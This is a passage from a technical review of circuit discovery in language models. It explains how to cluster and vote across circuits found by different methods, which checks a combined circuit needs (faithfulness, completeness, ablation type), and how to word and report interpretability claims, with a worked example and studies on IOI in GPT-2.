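Sometimes the alternatives are whole circuits. *Multiple consensus trees* notes that if genes have different histories, a single majority tree may contain few or no groups. The paper therefore divides the trees into clusters and builds a consensus tree for each. It credits the idea to Maddison, who found that groups of similar trees gave more detailed consensus trees than the whole collection did.

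Franco and colleagues similarly cluster their prompt-specific IOI circuits. They define the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index. Starting with each circuit in its own group, they repeatedly merge the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. They represent each final cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it.

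A majority vote can produce a path that no run returned. Choosing an existing circuit avoids this, but the chosen circuit keeps any errors from its own run. If a cluster has many circuits, the researcher could report both its majority circuit and its most typical member.

In GPT-2 small, each order of the names has its own cluster. The name mover 9.9 belongs to both clusters but responds to different signals in each. When the right name comes second, the head responds to a signal described as marking the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, the signals relate more generally to repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive.

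Other models divide the task differently. When Rai and colleagues clustered prompts for a Qwen model and a Llama model, prompts with the two name orders fell into the same cluster, and passive sentences mostly formed another. Clusters found in one model may therefore not exist in another.

A separate cluster doesn't prove that a separate mechanism exists. Before reporting two mechanisms, the researcher should test each cluster's circuit on the other cluster's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their frequency bands.

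Clustering circuits from several methods together can also group them by method. In Li and Subramani's study, circuits that different methods found for the same task overlapped less than circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. It is safer to cluster the prompts using one method, then run every method on each cluster and combine the results within that cluster.

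## Testing the combined circuit and wording the claim

A vote can produce a set of edges that no method returned or tested. In the worked example, majority rule keeps A1-B1, A2-B1, B1-C and B2-C, but none of the five runs returned exactly those four edges. The combined circuit is therefore a new hypothesis, and good results for the original circuits don't count as evidence for it.

### Six checks on a combined circuit

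Existing studies use each of these checks, but this order is a proposal. It puts checks early if they take little effort or if failing them would explain later failures.

| Check | What a failure points to |
|---|---|
| Every edge lies on a path from input to output | The vote dropped a linking edge, often one of several alternatives |
| The selected edges alone reproduce the behaviour | Missing edges, or, if the score is well above 1, missing edges that work against the answer |
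| Removing the circuit from the model stops the behaviour | A parallel route or a backup outside the circuit |
| The circuit matches its source circuits and beats random ones of equal size | If a source does better, the rule removed something useful; if random circuits do as well, the edges are arbitrary or the test is too easy |
| The circuit works on prompts that no run used | The circuit fits only the original prompts, or lacks a mechanism that other prompts need |
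| The circuit works with another type of ablation | The result depends on which information the ablation removes |

Passing the connection check is weak evidence by itself that a combined circuit performs well. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to all five conditions formed a single connected piece in every draw, but in the largest model those edges kept only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy.

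The next two checks are easiest to compare on one scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures completeness like faithfulness, but on the model without the circuit:

completeness = (model without the circuit − everything altered) / (whole model − everything altered)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The two scores can rank sets of heads differently. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting language models to languages with little training data, compares circuits of attention heads with control sets of heads. With zero ablation in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one control set preserved more accuracy than the circuit for several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the heads outside the set were redundant or had been interfering.

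Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits passed the removal check. Removing the circuit left no correct answers in 69 of 75 cases, and at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. Each circuit also beat 100 random edge sets of the same size. But the researchers didn't require the random edges to connect, so most of the sets probably couldn't carry a signal to the output. Random circuits with complete paths would be a harder test.

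The researchers tested the circuits on newly generated sequences from the same frequency band. Average accuracy was 99 to 102 percent of that on the original draw's test sequences. This rules out circuits that work only for particular words, but prompts with a different structure are a stricter test.

Results vary more when a test is repeated with a second type of ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four replacements for a removed head's output: zeros, averages, activations from other prompts, and random noise of a similar size. The probability that their measure ranked a known backup above another head stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. The choice of replacement mattered far more for the circuits from the copying task. Accuracy fell below 0.4 percent in the three largest models with zero ablation, but stayed between 14 and 68 percent across all five models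 with averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse to activations unlike any the model normally produces, so it isn't good evidence against the circuits.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than these six. It also replaces activations inside the circuit with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have few connections and reports that even part of causal scrubbing was much harder to pass than mean ablation. The paper relies on mean ablation instead, and also checks that removing the supposedly important parts destroys performance.

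### How the test changes the score

Concern about unstable faithfulness scores goes back to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, where Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The original test, which gave a score of 87 percent, replaced whole components outside the circuit with averages and treated each position in the text separately.

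Replacing edges instead of components raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100 percent in the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Using activations from individual altered sentences instead of averages generally lowered the score, as did ignoring positions.

The percentage recovered also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5.

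Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts. A researcher testing a combined circuit should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

A tiny transformer built from a known program shows why the type of ablation matters. At each position, it calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same in the normal and altered texts. Replacing its activation with one from an altered text therefore changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary, but it seems essential if the activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

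Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. If a combined circuit fails only with zero ablation, the missing edges may carry information that the normal and altered inputs share.

### Checking the worked example

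The table shows faithfulness for the source circuits, the majority circuit and the true six-edge circuit. The first test uses the original input, with A1 to A4 all on. The second switches off either A3 or A4 and gives the lower of the two scores. The third uses the original input again, but with mean ablation, averaging over equal numbers of normal and altered inputs.

| Circuit | Edges | Original input | A3 or A4 off | Mean ablation |
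|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, noising | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EAP, noising (both runs) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edge Pruning, noising | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EAP, denoising | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Majority of the five runs | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All six true edges | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The majority circuit fails the connection check because B2 has no input. It also does worse than the circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning, so the vote must have removed something useful. It does not stand out from random circuits either, because 20 of the 35 possible four-edge circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.5.

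But every circuit in the table passes the removal check with a completeness of 0, because they all contain B1-C and B2-C.

Mean ablation hides the fault in the majority circuit. The missing edges from A3 and A4 each carry the average value, 0.5, and their sum of 1 is enough to activate B2. A researcher who used only this test would accept a circuit with no working input to B2.

ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one of the two alternative inputs to B2, so their circuits match the model on the original input. Each circuit fails when the input it found is off and the other is on. The integer program that repaired the majority circuit also kept only one of the two, so the repaired circuit would fail in the same way. Only the six-edge circuit matches the model on all 16 combinations of A1 to A4.

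In a real study, the researcher could use these failures to repair the circuit, for example by patching the possible inputs to B2 at the same time. The researcher couldn't confirm the repair with the prompts that guided it, so the repaired circuit would need a final test on held-out prompts.

### Voting on claims instead of edges

Researchers can also turn each run's circuit into a statement about the model and count how many runs support each statement. This is like voting on the conclusion instead of the premises in List and Pettit's dilemma. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how stable such statements are. The work was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

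Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small with gradient methods from the EAP family. The preregistered plan varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the altered input, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Mahale left out one of the seven discovery objectives because it crashed from a software error. The remaining settings gave 15,840 combinations, called specifications. The threshold rule accepted no circuit for 8,279 of them, so 7,561 produced a claim.

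A fixed program converted each circuit into a claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", received 41.1 percent of the votes. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", received 28.5 percent, although it places the same behaviour at the opposite end of the model.

The chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims is

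1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where n is the number of specifications that give a particular claim, N is the total, and the sum covers all the claims. The result was 73.2 percent. Requiring everyone to use the same performance measure would lower it to 59.4 percent. Fixing any other single choice would lower it by about 3 percentage points at most.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. For random circuits, 38.2 percent of such pairs disagreed, so the discovered circuits contain some consistent information.

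The 27.1 percent average understates how often smaller circuits lead to different claims. It includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all lead to the same claim, probably because circuits this large involve almost every component. Without them, Mahale's figures imply that about 45 percent of pairs of equal-sized circuits lead to different claims.

### The proposed threshold for a claim

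Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to submit to a regulator only if the commonest claim's share is at least

1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the commonest claim needs 95, 90 and 80 percent of the votes. At 41.1 percent, it fails all three. Even the simplest version, with only two possible claims, reached just 72.9 percent.

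The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to decide which settings are correct, but its result still depends on which settings enter the vote. All the methods here use gradients, and the threshold rule discarded specifications very unevenly. It rejected 0.3 percent of those that measured the effect of removing a circuit, but 77.9 percent of those that measured how well a circuit works alone. The removal measure therefore accounted for 52 percent of the votes instead of the planned 25 percent. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026.

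The level of agreement also depends on how the claim is worded. In the worked example, if the claim is the complete list of edges, the most common list gets two votes out of five, and 90 percent of the pairs of runs disagree. If the claim is only that B1 and B2 both affect C, all five runs support it. A researcher can therefore pass any threshold by making the claim vague enough, so researchers should settle the wording before the vote.

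Nor does a high share show that a claim is true, since the runs may share a blind spot.

### Do different circuits work alike?

Mahale's results seem to contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable. If that were true of Mahale's circuits, many of the conflicting claims would describe equally valid routes through the model. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015:

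kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report low kappa values. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Mahale and Bayat Makou's team disagree less about the measurements than about what they mean. The team relies mainly on each circuit's accuracy under other conditions, while Mahale relies on kappa.

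Kappa is a poor test of whether two accurate circuits work alike. Suppose two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 90.5 prompts, and kappa is zero. If three of their five mistakes coincide, they agree on 96 prompts, and kappa is 0.58. Kappa therefore depends entirely on a few mistakes, which small disturbances may cause even if both circuits use the same mechanism for the other prompts.

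The choice of prompts could also explain the low values. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' same-band pairs, the two circuits come from different draws, each with new sequences. If the comparison paired results from different sequences, kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. Circuits from different bands can share a test set, which may be why their kappa is higher. Mahale's random seeds also change the prompts, and Mahale doesn't say whether both circuits in a pair were tested on the same ones.

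Circuit quality explains another part of the gap. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges. Accuracy at the low end of the size range was 51 percent, about what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, but that is not evidence about how the model works. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on ACDC, whose circuits were far more accurate than EAP-IG's at the same sizes.

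Quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mahale's kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95 percent. When accuracy is that high, the problem with rare mistakes is a more likely cause.

The effect of the ablation on agreement is harder to judge. Bayat Makou and colleagues' agreement figures come from circuits found and tested with the same type of ablation, whereas Mahale's specifications include seven types. Since the ablation partly defines the task, the two circuits in some of Mahale's pairs may be doing different tasks. Mahale reports kappa for each circuit size but not for each type of ablation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

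Mahale's kappa therefore doesn't refute the finding that different circuits can be interchangeable. But nobody has shown that the two circuits in question are interchangeable, so that finding can't be used to defend Mahale's claims. A better test would run both circuits on the same prompts with the same ablation, and compare their logit differences on each prompt instead of only right and wrong answers. Repeated runs with identical settings would show how much agreement to expect.

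### A form for the final claim

The wording of a claim should show which parts come from the vote and which from later tests. Lan and colleagues call for auditing systems that trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. As a precedent, they cite MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about experiments on gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

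The following form is a proposal, filled in for the worked example.

| Part of the claim | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | C rises from 0 to 2 when A1 to A4 switch on together; the altered input has all four off |
| Runs and their grouping | Five runs of three algorithms, in four groups, because the two noising runs of EAP returned the same circuit; only one run uses denoising |
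| Rule and threshold, fixed in advance | Keep edges that more than half of the groups find |
| Agreed core | B1-C and B2-C (four groups of four); A1-B1 and A2-B1 (three of four), both necessary for B1 |
| Alternatives | A3-B2 or A4-B2 (two groups of four each); below the threshold, but patching them together showed that B2 needs one of them |
| Single-method edges | A5-C, found only by EAP with noising; rejected, because patching it has no effect in either direction, alone or with the other edges |
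| Test results | Agreed core alone: faithfulness 0.5. With both alternatives: faithfulness 1, completeness 0, correct on all 16 combinations of A1 to A4, and faithfulness still 1 with mean ablation |

In a real study, the entry for edges found by only one method would often include unresolved ones. The test results should include failures and the spread across prompts.

It would be inaccurate to summarise the same evidence as "Five methods agree that the circuit for C consists of A1-B1, A2-B1, B1-C and B2-C." The evidence comes from five runs of three algorithms, and only B1-C and B2-C appear in every run. The four edges together reproduce only half of the behaviour. "The circuit" also implies that nothing else contributes, but activating B2 requires A3 or A4.

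A more accurate summary would be: "C depends on B1, which needs both A1 and A2, and on B2, which needs either A3 or A4. The vote identified the inputs to B1, and a later patching experiment identified the inputs to B2."
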